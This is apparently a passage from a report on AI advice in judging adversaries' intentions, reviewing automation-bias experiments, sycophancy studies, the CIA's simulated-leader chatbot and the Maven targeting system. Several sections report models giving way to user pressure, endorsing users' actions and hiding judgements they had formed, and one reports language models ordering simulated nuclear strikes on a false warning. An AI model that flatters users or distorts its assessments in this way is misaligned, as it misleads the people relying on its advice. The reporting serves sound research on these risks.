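### West Point cadets and the public

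Three years later, some of the same researchers gave the task to cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answer 6.5 per cent of the time and the public 11.6 per cent. The paper doesn't explain why its summary statistics give rates about twice as high, 14 and 23 per cent, but the cadets switched much less often in both sets of figures.

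| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched after advice labelled AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Switched after advice labelled human | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Switched when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets therefore responded to how well tested the adviser was and hardly at all to whether it was a machine, while the public responded to neither. Kahn and colleagues read this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the public's.

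However, chance decided whether each recommendation was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other. The cadets could not have known this, and it is reasonable to trust a tested system more. But a label can make people rely more on a system that is no more accurate. An official who hears that a system has passed extensive tests may not ask whether the tests included a crisis.

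Kahn and colleagues measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a picture guide. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent. The totals behind these percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

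They also report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. The trial counts suggest that many of these cases were people keeping an answer the AI had just confirmed, which is not aversion. The cadets' figure is 229 out of 516 rounds, and the AI was probably right in about 258 of the 516. If the cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as they were during practice, the AI merely confirmed them in about 200 of those 258 rounds. The similar percentages could also hide a real difference between the groups, because the public had scored only 52 per cent during practice.

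The design also favoured people who stuck to their first answers. Suppose a person's first answer is right 70 per cent of the time, and the person switches to the AI's answer in a quarter of disagreements. If the AI is right half the time, as in this experiment, switching lowers the person's accuracy to 65 per cent. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, switching at the same rate raises it to 75 per cent. Cadets who seldom switched did well here, but with a more accurate AI they might have done better by switching more often.

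Training may explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the comparison can't establish this because the two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets all attended West Point, a selective American institution, and took the survey in 2025, whereas the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

### Why intent is harder to check

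Participants in this experiment could identify an aircraft by the taper of its wings, the shape of its wingtips and the shape of its tail. If they doubted the AI, they could compare these features with the guide. No such guide exists for a foreign leader's intentions, and the adversary may be trying to make the visible signs misleading.

Judging intent is more like the harder rounds, in which one feature was completely hidden. Kahn and colleagues excluded these rounds from their count of mistakes because participants could not verify the advice. In the larger survey, people given AI advice switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. That was not necessarily an error, since people who can see less have more reason to rely on an adviser. But it suggests that leaders will rely on AI more when they are less able to catch its mistakes.

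Leaders may also get less feedback on their judgments. A duty officer who misidentifies aircraft in training can learn the right answer within seconds, but a leader who stands firm and sees no attack may never find out whether the adversary was deterred or never planned to attack.

Kahn and colleagues also cite research by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, in which military respondents trusted AI in principle but took a conservative view of how the armed forces should use it. These attitudes do not show how an officer would respond to a specific warning in a crisis.

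### A false warning of nuclear attack

A small student experiment came closer to testing judgements of intent. It put 113 people in a position like Stanislav Petrov's, with a machine warning of a nuclear attack that other evidence did not support. Each person worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, with one minute and 45 seconds for each. They read 25 warning indicators, estimated the chance that North Korea would launch, and decided whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

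Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from a specialised language model. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly reassuring, but the assessment put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Among people who had seen the system perform well in all four earlier crises, 31.4 per cent ordered the strike, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without AI advice. People who trusted the system also raised their own estimates of the danger, so the advice changed their beliefs about the adversary as well as their actions.

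The third group had seen the system raise one plainly unreasonable alarm. In the final crisis, 9.1 per cent of them launched, almost the same share as without AI. This fits a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

It is less clear whether one failure should have changed people's minds so much. Someone who started with no idea how reliable the system was could reasonably put its chance of being right next time at 83 per cent after four successes in four crises, and at 67 per cent after three in four. The drop is modest, yet the group behaved as if it had no adviser. Ignoring the system was the right choice here, because its assessment was based on the same 25 indicators that participants could read. The experiment had no case in which the AI was right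 and the indicators were misleading, so it could not measure the harm such distrust might do.

The groups were also small, and the launch rates correspond to about 11 of 35 people with the reliable system and 3 of 34 without it. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and the result depends on a single test crisis. No group had a human adviser, so the experiment can't rule out that people would have followed a trusted colleague just as readily, as participants did in the aircraft task.

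The same test on two older language models produced a similar pattern. Without the AI warning, neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 launched in ten attempts at the final crisis. With it, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its justification cited the indicators but not the warning. If one AI system summarised another's output in this way, a leader could mistake a repeated false alarm for a separate reading of the evidence.

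None of these experiments measured how accurately serving officials read an adversary's intentions after receiving a language model's advice. The nearest measure is the set of launch estimates in the student experiment, which participants made individually, with no colleagues to consult.

### How often models side with their users

The advisers in these experiments gave the same advice whatever the participant believed. A chatbot can adapt its answer to the person asking, and several studies have measured how often doing so makes the answer less accurate.

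Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, illustrate their test with a question about intent. A team leader suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A good adviser should reply that the missed deadline does not prove this, and should keep that answer if the team leader merely insists. If the team leader produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it, the adviser should change its answer.

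Researchers tested eight recent models for sycophancy in 390 conversations, in which another model played a user who pushed back over five messages. The share of conversations in which a model gave way ranged from 26 per cent for Grok 4.6 to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers deliberately chose difficult scenarios, so these rates do not represent everyday use. The most common failure was abandoning a sound position under pressure alone. Of all the failures, 94 per cent came after the first reply, so a single-question test would miss most of them. A president who returns to the same suspicion throughout an evening is more likely to hear an AI adviser confirm it than one who asks once.

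No model refused to change its position in any of the runs when the user supplied good evidence. An instruction to put accuracy first cut sycophancy, from 27 to 3 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, although Kimi K3 still gave way in 22 per cent of conversations. The instruction also made most of the models respond more coldly to users who had shared something painful, which matters less in a situation room than in everyday use.

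Models can also give different verdicts on the same conduct depending on whom they are addressing. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested seven models on people's accounts of their own behaviour. Each model first judged the account independently, then replied to the person. Models that had judged someone to be in the wrong often left this out of the reply. The Claude model did so least, but still in 27.7 per cent of cases. An analyst who asks for a neutral assessment could therefore get a franker answer than the leader whose policy is at issue.

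### What agreement does to the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They then tested how such endorsement affected 2,405 participants in three experiments. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

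In an earlier version of the paper, under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. In a crisis, this would be the most harmful omission, because a leader needs to know how a military alert looks to the adversary. But the participants described only their own side of the quarrel, so the researchers could not measure how accurately they understood the other person. The experiment shows that agreement from the AI made people more certain and less conciliatory, but not how often they were mistaken.

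These effects were the same whether participants were told that a reply came from an AI or a person. Participants who thought the adviser was objective were swayed more. That supports Yarhi-Milo's worry about leaders who hear their own assumptions repeated as if they were impartial analysis.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports an experiment in which 557 participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, with a chatbot supplying further examples. The correct answer was that all three numbers were even. A person who guesses "numbers that go up by two" learns nothing from 8, 10, 12, because that sequence fits both the guess and the actual rule. A sequence such as 2, 8, 14, which fits only the actual rule, would show that the guess was wrong.

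With an ordinary chatbot, 5.9 per cent of participants found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5 points out of 100. When the chatbot showed even numbers chosen at random, 29.5 per cent found it and average confidence fell by 57 points. Most people in the second group still failed, but they had learned that their first idea was wrong. A leader who is unsure after a briefing whether the adversary is bluffing is better placed than one who is wrongly certain, because the unsure leader has a reason to choose a policy that would still work if they have misread the adversary.

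The chatbot did this damage without flattery. Of the participants who used a version told to praise them, 11.8 per cent found the rule, which was no worse than with the ordinary version. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that a warm, human style had no more effect on people's judgements than a neutral, machine-like one. A government system that selects evidence to fit a leader's view could therefore mislead the leader as much as a gushing chatbot, even if it writes in the dry style of an intelligence report.

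### When slanted advice still helped

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the main evidence against the fear that sycophancy drives people to extremes. About 1,500 Americans made decisions in 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting a company's earnings and updating a probability after new evidence. After saying which way they were leaning, some decided alone, while others talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding.

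The chatbot was sycophantic, and 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without it. The chatbot also made people slightly more accurate on tasks that had a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 per cent had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

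The likely reason is that people learned something new from the remaining 38 per cent of considerations and from facts and figures. Experienced users may also have given less weight to the chatbot's agreement. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, 77 per cent of its considerations supported the user and the benefit almost disappeared, though people still did not move further apart than those who had decided alone.

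These findings are compatible with those from the number game, because the investment chatbot could supply relevant knowledge that the user lacked, whereas the chatbot in the game mostly returned examples that fit the user's own guess. An AI adviser in a crisis could do either. It might tell a leader that the adversary has held the same exercise every spring for a decade, which is useful even if the rest of the answer is flattery. But if it has only the leader's briefing papers and theory, it can offer little except agreement.

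Advice can bring people's judgements closer together without making all of them more accurate. If one minister rightly thinks an attack is likely and another wrongly thinks it is unlikely, advice that draws their views together makes the second minister's judgement better and the first's worse. Participants also became more confident in their decisions, including on questions with no correct answer.

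Users may not push companies towards ever more flattering models. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants preferred a sycophantic chatbot to one that told them they were wrong. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found an extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary version. People seem to like some agreement but tire of too much. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found that all of them favoured the user's side, though this slant had not grown since 2024.

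### Whether a person with AI beats the better of the two

Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who had AI help with people who had none. A government also needs to know whether a leader and an AI adviser together are more accurate than either would be alone, because people can gain from AI advice and still be less accurate than the AI.

Suppose a leader judges correctly whether an adversary is bluffing in 70 of 100 crises, an AI system does so in 80, and their errors are independent. Both will be right in 56 crises and both wrong in 6. They will disagree in the other 38, with the AI right in 24 and the leader in 14. A leader who settles each disagreement by tossing a coin will be right in 75 crises on average, better than the leader alone but worse than the AI. To beat the AI, the leader must pick the right side in at least 25 of the 38 disagreements, which requires some way of telling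 when the AI is wrong.

In the easier aircraft rounds, the picture guide provided one. In a crisis, a leader can add something if he or she has information the AI lacks, such as what an envoy heard in private that morning. But Yarhi-Milo's archival research suggests that leaders also trust their personal impressions of an opponent too much, so they may overrule the AI because of the evidence most likely to mislead them.

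A formula can sometimes combine two sources better than a person choosing between them. Researchers who blended the AIA Forecaster's estimates with market prices could calculate how much weight to give each because they had many past questions with known answers. Few such answers exist for an adversary's intentions, so a leader has to set the weights by judgement.

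## What is known about systems in use

The clearest public example of an AI tool for judging adversary intent is a CIA chatbot that imitates foreign leaders. Most other systems that officials have described summarise documents, find targets or speed up staff work, so their effect on how anyone reads an adversary's intentions has to be inferred.

### The CIA's simulated leaders

Teams of CIA analysts write profiles of foreign leaders, based on spies' reports and public information, to predict how those leaders will behave. In January 2025 the New York Times reported that the agency had developed a tool that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), The Star's reprint of the article, describes the tool as an aid to this profiling, so the tool probably also draws on both secret and public material.

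Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, praised the tool for how quickly and cheaply the agency had put it into use. No one in the article said how often the simulated leaders answer as the real leaders would. The article names analysts as the tool's users and does not mention any president or minister consulting it.

A chatbot can answer in a leader's voice even when nothing in the leader's profile supports the answer, whereas an analyst writing a profile can admit that nobody knows how the leader would respond to a blockade. If the CIA's tool works like an ordinary chatbot, it fills such gaps from its general training text, and an analyst using it may not notice where knowledge of the leader ran out. In 1962, American analysts slipped into mirror-imaging where their own knowledge of a leader ran out. The agency may have guarded against this, for instance by linking each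 answer to the reports behind it, but the article mentions no such safeguard.

### From Osiris to AI coworkers

Osiris, an earlier CIA assistant, had a more modest task. Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies used it to search public and commercially available data, get annotated summaries and ask follow-up questions. Mulchandani said that language models were best treated like a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but also of bias and invention. He would not say whether the CIA was using them for anything important on classified networks.

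Bajak also reports that Rhombus Power, a contractor, used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance, with 80 per cent certainty. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.04, where 0 is perfect, but the system's accuracy cannot be judged without the firm's other forecasts. If Rhombus had also given an 80 per cent chance to nine wars that never happened, its average score would be 0.58, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50 per cent every time. The public cannot check the firm's record, because Rhombus does not name the government customers who receive its warnings.

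In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he expected AI "coworkers" to help draft key judgements and compare drafts with the agency's standards, though he said they would not do analysts' thinking for them. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says nobody was involved in writing the report, a stronger claim than the one Defense One attributes to Ellis. Neither account gives the report's subject, so it may not have concerned a foreign government's intentions.

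Key judgements are the part of an assessment that busy leaders are most likely to read. An AI system that drafts them could play down a doubt that the full text admits, as American analysts did in 1984, or make it more prominent. Linda Weissgold, a former head of analysis at the CIA, told Bajak that no president would accept an assessment on the grounds that "the black box just told me so". But if an analyst signs a judgement, the president may never learn that software drafted it.

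Pfaff (2026) argues in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's own journal, that existing policy gives intelligence agencies no way to audit AI's influence on their analysis or validate judgements that come from machines. Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, expects analysts to give too much weight to authoritative-sounding text and to drift towards mainstream interpretations. Her article reports no measurements of these effects, but it shows that the concern exists within the intelligence agencies as well as among outside critics. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has said that the agency has to move fast because a risk-free approach to new technology "doesn't exist", as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*.

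### Maven in the war against Iran

The Maven Smart System is a much better documented AI decision-support system. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, and the data company Palantir now builds the software. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models label possible targets in video from drones and satellites, and people check the labels. Maven then ranks the forces that could strike each target, and an officer can order the strike from the same screen.

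According to CSIS, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. The Washington Post, citing three anonymous people familiar with the system, reported early on that Maven and Anthropic's Claude were helping to find and prioritise targets (The News International, *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, publicly confirmed that his forces used AI to sift data, but DefenseScoop noted that he named no systems. Then, at a Palantir conference on 12 March, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, described Maven's role.

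The published measures of Maven's performance mostly concern speed and staff numbers. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures do not measure how well anyone understood the enemy's plans. A system could find every Iranian missile launcher without predicting whether Iran's leaders would close the Strait of Hormuz. Srivatsan says planning software ranked a closure low before the war, but neither CSIS nor Klare describes Maven making such a forecast.

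CSIS reports one statement that connects Maven to intent. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency that analyses satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop possible responses. He was well placed to know, but he was describing what the models can do, and he gave no example of an officer using one to judge what Iran intended. He also gave no measure of how accurate such a judgement would be.

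Until 2026 Anthropic supplied the only language models in Maven. A Pentagon official, Emil Michael, described the department as "single-threaded on one vendor". Officers in different commands who asked Maven about an enemy would have consulted the same company's models, which makes correlated errors more likely. The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude and has made agreements with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. More suppliers could bring more variety, but each new model would need its own tests, because the old model's record is a poor guide to how the new one interprets an opponent's intentions.

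### How a targeting system could affect a reading of intent

Maven combines radar, imagery and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield for commanders. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Comparing several systems by hand was slow, but it let officers see where the sources disagreed. A combined picture helps commanders judge an adversary's intent only if it still shows those disagreements.

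Better detection can also look like a change in the adversary's behaviour. Suppose a government keeps 100 military trucks near a border all year. Analysts checking images by hand find 30, and new software later finds 90. The commander now sees three times as many trucks, although the government has sent no more. Unless someone corrects for the improved detection, a routine deployment will look like preparation for an attack. The KGB's reports of the early 1980s misled Moscow in a similar way.

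Maven also shows some kinds of evidence more vividly than others. Launchers and vehicles appear on a map, while a quarrel in the adversary's cabinet or a private message through a neutral embassy may not appear at all. Yarhi-Milo found that intelligence agencies tend to infer an adversary's intentions from its weapons, and a system that counts weapons faster could strengthen that habit. In *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026), the strategist M.L.R. Smith argues more generally that AI affects how officers interpret their purposes, question assumptions and come up with alternatives. These effects are plausible, but no public account measures them in Maven's users.

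The war's best-known targeting error shows how hard it is to determine an AI system's role in a mistake. On 28 February an American cruise missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and more than 170 people died. The school had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had become civilian. Klare cites a preliminary assessment that the site went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. He also cites officials who blamed human error and thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and he concludes that AI's role is unclear. Investigators could at least examine a ruined building and an outdated map, but a commander's misreading of an adversary's intentions may leave no comparable evidence.

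### NATO's Maven

NATO's version of Maven reached what the alliance calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* traces the announcement to a press release of 30 June, though some accounts date the milestone to August, when NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) appeared. The declaration means that the software met the requirements of NATO's operational command. A NATO security board has also approved it for classified networks. Neither decision established that Maven improves judgements about Russia. In March, a NATO deputy commander, Vice Admiral James Morley, had told Janes that his colleagues were "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

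NATO may also want Maven to warn of Russian moves, which would bring the system closer to judging intent. In *NATO to use Maven to track Russian troop movements*, an article for the Russian state outlet Vesti, Alexei Petrov (2026) quotes The Times of London as writing that Maven will alert officials to worrying changes in Moscow's posture that require a response. The quotation is second-hand and translated, so its exact wording deserves little weight. If it is broadly right, someone has to decide which changes count as worrying, and that decision will depend on an assumption about what Russia does before an attack, much as VRYAN's critical score of 40 did.

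NATO has also begun to connect its Maven system to those of member countries, including the United States, Britain and Poland. A warning could then reach every ally within minutes. But if one country mislabels a convoy and the error appears on all the others' screens, the allies may mistake that one report for several separate sightings.

### Software that plays the enemy

According to the Joint Warfare Centre, NATO used Maven to automate the opposing forces' responses in the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026. In November, officers tried out AI agents at Oxford Brookes University in a scenario called Winter Storm 2030, in which NATO faces Russian aggression in the Arctic. Forces News' *Nato wargame trains army of AI agents to counter Russian aggression* describes an agent recommending where to send a radar aircraft. One officer, Captain Justin Cobb, received a six-page preliminary order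 45 seconds after giving the software a detailed prompt, and estimated that help with the format and language alone had saved him two days. The scenario specified that Russia was the aggressor, so the agents helped officers respond to an attack rather than judge whether one was coming.

American forces are doing something similar. Harper reported plans in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (October 2026) for Marines and other service members to play against an AI-controlled adversary in games involving drone swarms and carrier strike groups. In *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, Garinet and Murphy (2026) want such opponents in officer training because they can adapt as real adversaries do. They expect the training to make young officers more creative, adaptable and confident. Greater confidence would be a benefit only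 if the officers' accuracy rose with it, and Friedman's officials were already overconfident. Officers who practise for years against one program may also come to expect a foreign general to act as it does.

Other countries' systems are harder to assess. The French Army has built a language model, Berthier, for its staff officers, and Ruitenberg (2026), in *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*, reported plans to test it. Ukraine uses several systems that combine battlefield data and make recommendations, and Israel has used others to generate targets in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues write that China and Russia, like the United States, are experimenting with decision support in their command structures. None of these accounts describes a Chinese or Russian counterpart to the CIA's simulated leaders, which could mean either that none exists or that it is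 secret.

None of these sources documents a head of government, or a close adviser to one, using AI to judge an adversary's intentions. The documented users are analysts, staff officers and commanders. Their conclusions reach leaders, so AI may already influence what leaders believe even if they never use it themselves.

### What outsiders cannot see

Officials and companies choose what to disclose about classified systems, and they have more reason to publicise a fast exercise or a correct forecast than a false warning. The public record therefore probably makes the systems look better than they are. Successes could also be missing from it, because an agency that had used AI to read a foreign leader's plans correctly would not want that leader to know.

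Records of failures may take decades to become public. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's study of the 1983 war scare became public in 2015, 32 years after the scare. With the same delay, a study of the 2026 war would become public in 2058.

Even with full access to the files, researchers could not tell what a leader would have believed without the AI's advice. The files could show that a president read an AI-drafted assessment on Monday and ordered an alert on Tuesday, but the president might have ordered the alert anyway, on a general's advice or after a phone call with the other leader.

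### Records that would allow a test

Agencies could measure part of AI's effect if analysts recorded a probability estimate before and after seeing the AI's output. Pfaff proposes that they also mark which parts of a product came from AI, record the prompts and keep audit logs. If agencies also kept the underlying reports and a record of the model's version, reviewers could later check whether the AI's advice had made estimates more or less accurate, and whether it had drawn on anything the analyst had not already read.

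Agencies would have to start keeping these records before a crisis, because finished reports leave out most of this information. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* says that reports usually omit the explanations an analyst considered and the biases weighed in each source. It argues that AI tools could record such steps as the analyst works.

A large review of past intelligence reports is feasible. In February 2026 the CIA announced that it would retract or substantially revise 19 reports after the President's Intelligence Advisory Board had examined hundreds from the past decade. That review looked for political bias and failures of analytic standards, not for the effects of AI. A similar review could compare the accuracy of AI-assisted judgements with that of other judgements on comparable questions, though the comparison would be misleading if analysts used AI mainly for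 the hardest cases.

Exercises avoid that problem, because organisers can randomly assign AI advice to teams and fix the adversary's true intentions in advance. NATO could do this as it extends Maven beyond its operational command. It should not simply compare officers who use Maven with those who don't. According to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, many middle-ranking officers prefer to carry on as before, and they may differ in experience from those who are keen to use it.

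The CIA could test its simulated leaders by recording each chatbot's prediction before the real leader decides, along with the prediction of a human profiler who has not seen the chatbot's answer. Suppose the profilers are right 60 per cent of the time and the chatbots 70 per cent. If each group predicted a separate set of decisions, the agency would need about 350 decisions in each set for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would need fewer if both predicted the same decisions, but probably still more than any one leader makes in crises. The agency would have to pool routine decisions by many leaders. Those results might not carry over to crises, because a chatbot that predicts a president's trade policy well might still fail to predict whether he will go to war.

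## Ways of organising AI advice that could protect human judgement

Governments already use AI advice without the results of such tests, so they need procedures that limit the harm when the advice is wrong. Intelligence agencies and their critics developed some of these procedures decades ago to protect leaders from human analysts' mistakes. Researchers have recently begun to test versions that include an AI system.

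### Weighing the cost of a mistake

After studying the 1983 war scare, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board recommended that, when the stakes are very high and the evidence conflicts, analysts set out each major interpretation in full and give it two weights. One is the rough probability that the interpretation is right, for which a phrase such as "two to one" would be enough. The other is the danger to the country of rejecting the interpretation if it is right. The procedure is meant to prevent overconfidence in a single reading and the mirror-imaging that often comes with it.

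The Board sketched three interpretations of Soviet behaviour in 1984. Soviet leaders might have been spreading propaganda to stop the new American missiles. Rival factions in the Kremlin might have found it useful to exaggerate the American threat. Or the leaders might really have feared a first strike. Wrongly believing that the fear was real would probably not have led the United States to do anything dangerous, but wrongly dismissing it could have led it to hold a provocative exercise or move forces in a way that set off the Soviet warning system.

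Suppose analysts put the chance that an adversary truly fears attack at 20 per cent. On an arbitrary scale, dismissing a real fear does 100 units of harm, because it could lead to war. Believing a fear that is only propaganda does 10 units, because the government needlessly cancels a useful exercise.

| Policy | Cost if the fear is real (20%) | Cost if it is not (80%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
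| Dismiss the fear | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Credit the fear | 0 | 10 | 8 |

Caution is the better policy here even though real fear is unlikely. It has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of real fear is above 10 in 110, or about 9 per cent, so analysts who put that chance at 15 and 30 per cent can still recommend the same policy. The leader should still put the chance at 20 per cent. A leader who came to see the fear as likely because it was dangerous would be acting sensibly but would no longer be well calibrated.

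The better choice depends on how harmful each mistake would be, as well as on how likely the fear is to be real. If treating a false fear as real had a harm of 40, because the adversary would use the concession to seize territory, the expected harm would be 32 and dismissing the fear would be the better choice. No intelligence report can supply these harm figures, because they depend on what a government values. An AI system that produced only a final ranking of policies would have chosen the figures for the leader.

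The procedure can also justify rash action. Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, report on a workshop where participants discussed how leaders might escalate "just in case", because doing nothing felt too risky. A general could claim that there is a 2 per cent chance of an enemy attack, that failing to pre-empt it would cause 1,000 units of harm, and that striking first by mistake would cause only 10. The expected harm is then 20 for waiting and about 10 for striking. The figure of 10 is too low, because a mistaken first strike would start the war it was supposed to prevent. If that mistake also caused 1,000 units of harm, striking first would make sense only if an attack were more likely than not.

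No published experiment appears to have tested the Board's procedure. The procedure need not take long in a crisis, and an AI system could draft the interpretations and recalculate the result for different costs within minutes. But the true explanation may not be on anyone's list. The Board also doubted that any simple organisational change would produce such estimates unless leaders insisted on them.

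### Comparing explanations against the evidence

The Board's procedure requires probabilities, and Heuer's *analysis of competing hypotheses* is a well-known way to rank explanations by likelihood. An analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then rates how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 to 2. The analyst drops items that fit every explanation equally well and adds up only the negative ratings. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first. Heuer wanted to stop analysts from collecting only evidence that supported the explanation they already favoured.

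In 1983, Soviet aircraft on alert would have been consistent with both fear and posturing, so that row of the table would have done little to distinguish between them. The army trucks that the Soviet Union withheld from the harvest were less consistent with propaganda, because withholding them was expensive.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, object that the method ignores evidence that supports an explanation. If four items strongly support an explanation and one strongly contradicts it, the explanation scores −2. It ranks below an explanation that has almost no support but only one mild contradiction, which scores −1. This could help a deceptive adversary, because one convincing forgery might push the true explanation down the list.

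The researchers tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had just been trained in it. The analysts read about a fictional region with four tribes and estimated the probability that a detained man belonged to each. They knew the size of each tribe, how common 12 traits were in each, and which traits the man had, so the researchers could calculate the right answers. The method made analysts much better at recognising which traits were informative, but it did not make their estimates more accurate. Analysts who used it were off by 26 percentage points on average and the others by 21, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the comparison group also drew up a table without being told to, so the trial did not compare a structured approach with an unstructured one.

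A simple correction worked better. The man belonged to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have totalled 100 per cent, but they averaged 177 per cent among analysts using the method and 154 per cent among the rest. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's figures to total 100, so that estimates of 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent became 15, 25, 35 and 25. This cut the average error by 35 per cent. Averaging the corrected estimates of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 per cent, and combining just two or three analysts' estimates achieved most of that further gain.

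Software could make both corrections instantly during a crisis. A leader's staff could at least check that the chances of an attack, a bluff and a routine exercise do not add up to more than 100 per cent. But averaging mainly removes errors that differ from person to person. If every analyst assumes that the adversary thinks as they do, the average will contain the same mistake. The analysts in the trial had exact frequencies and a truthful detainee, whereas in a crisis the frequencies are guesses and the adversary may be lying.

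*GroundWork* (2026) describes a prototype that uses a language model for a similar comparison. In its intelligence example, an analyst writes two competing judgements about the next five years and uses the software to evaluate both against a collection of documents. The analyst still decides which explanations to consider. The developers assessed the prototype with worked scenarios and expert comments, which can show that it is useful but not that it makes analysts more accurate.

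### Judging before seeing the advice

People find it hard to form an independent view once they have read someone else's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who saw an AI's estimate moved their own first estimates about halfway towards it, and relied on it more under time pressure. Moving halfway is appropriate when the two estimates are independent and equally good, but people may move just as far when the AI's estimate adds no information.

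Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, found a similar effect among 278 people who judged products from customer reviews and an AI summary. The summary influenced people more when they read it first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either order. People also often underestimated the summary's influence on them. A minister who reads an AI summary of the cables before the cables themselves may therefore sincerely believe that the cables were decisive. However, the study tested judgements about products such as a dog leash, which are very different from judgements about a blockade.

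An obvious remedy for automation bias is to make people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) compared radiologists who saw an AI's reading at the start with others who first had to make a provisional diagnosis. The second group agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. The extra step did not lengthen the task. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reviews other studies and reports that judging first reduces reliance on wrong advice, but that experts who do so also make less use of an AI that is more accurate than they are.

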